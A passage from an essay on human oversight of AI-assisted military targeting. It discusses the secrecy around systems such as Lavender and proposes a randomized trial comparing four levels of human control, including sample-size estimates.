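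Without records, even basic facts stay in dispute. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the *Washington Post*, think that early reports of Israeli officers spending only seconds on each of Lavender's targets were probably incorrect. The officers who spoke to *+972* gave a different account, and outsiders have no logs to check either version against. Most of what the public knows about supervised weapons comes from leaks and from accidents too serious to hide. Such cases can show how a failure happened, but nobody can calculate an error rate from them. This secrecy gives no reason to think that the laboratory findings overstate or understate the problem in military targeting, but it prevents anyone from finding out which they do.

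### A study that would settle more

The most useful experiment would give the same targets to trained teams that work under different forms of control. Each team might consist of an intelligence analyst, a legal adviser and an officer with authority to approve attacks. Researchers would assign the teams at random to one of four arrangements:

- choosing targets from the intelligence themselves;
- choosing from an unranked list that software had drawn up;
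- approving or rejecting one nomination at a time; or
- having a limited time to veto each attack.

These correspond to the first four of Sharkey's levels, and none of the earlier experiments compared all four.

Some of the targets would be unlawful, and teams could find the evidence if they looked for it. Ekelhof mentions a hospital that fighters use as a command centre and then leave, after which local people begin to return. A team would attack it if they relied on last week's report instead of opening this morning's images. Independent lawyers would review these cases beforehand, and the researchers would discard any on which the lawyers disagreed. For proportionality, where disagreement is normal, the researchers would show only some teams a recommendation and measure how much it changed their decisions.

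The trial would need to test every arrangement in both slow and hurried sessions, because otherwise a poor result for veto control might be due only to the deadline. An opposing team would study the software and try to fool it. Half the teams would learn about their wrongful attacks afterwards, while the others would see only that the weapon had hit its aim point, as officers often do. The trial should last weeks, and unlawful targets should be rare. The vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that people searching medical images miss more as disease becomes less common, so a trial in which every fifth target was unlawful would overstate how often the teams catch them.

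The researchers would count unlawful attacks, lawful targets that teams wrongly rejected, and how often a team opened the evidence that should have stopped the attack. As in any test with planted errors, the first unlawful target would matter most. Suppose that 40% of teams under approval control would attack it, compared with 20% of teams that choose their own targets. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, the researchers would need about 82 teams in each arrangement, or 328 teams and 984 people in total. Comparing slow with hurried sessions would require more teams. The study would be expensive but possible, since the *Black Box Warfare* experiments tested more than twice as many military personnel.

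Participants would still know that nobody would die, so the trial would be better at comparing the four arrangements than at predicting how many wrongful attacks would occur in a war. Testing experienced officers, non-commissioned officers and teams, as Kahn and colleagues have suggested, would be a start. An armed force that agreed to the full trial would also have to promise beforehand to let the researchers publish the results, because it would have an obvious reason to classify bad ones.
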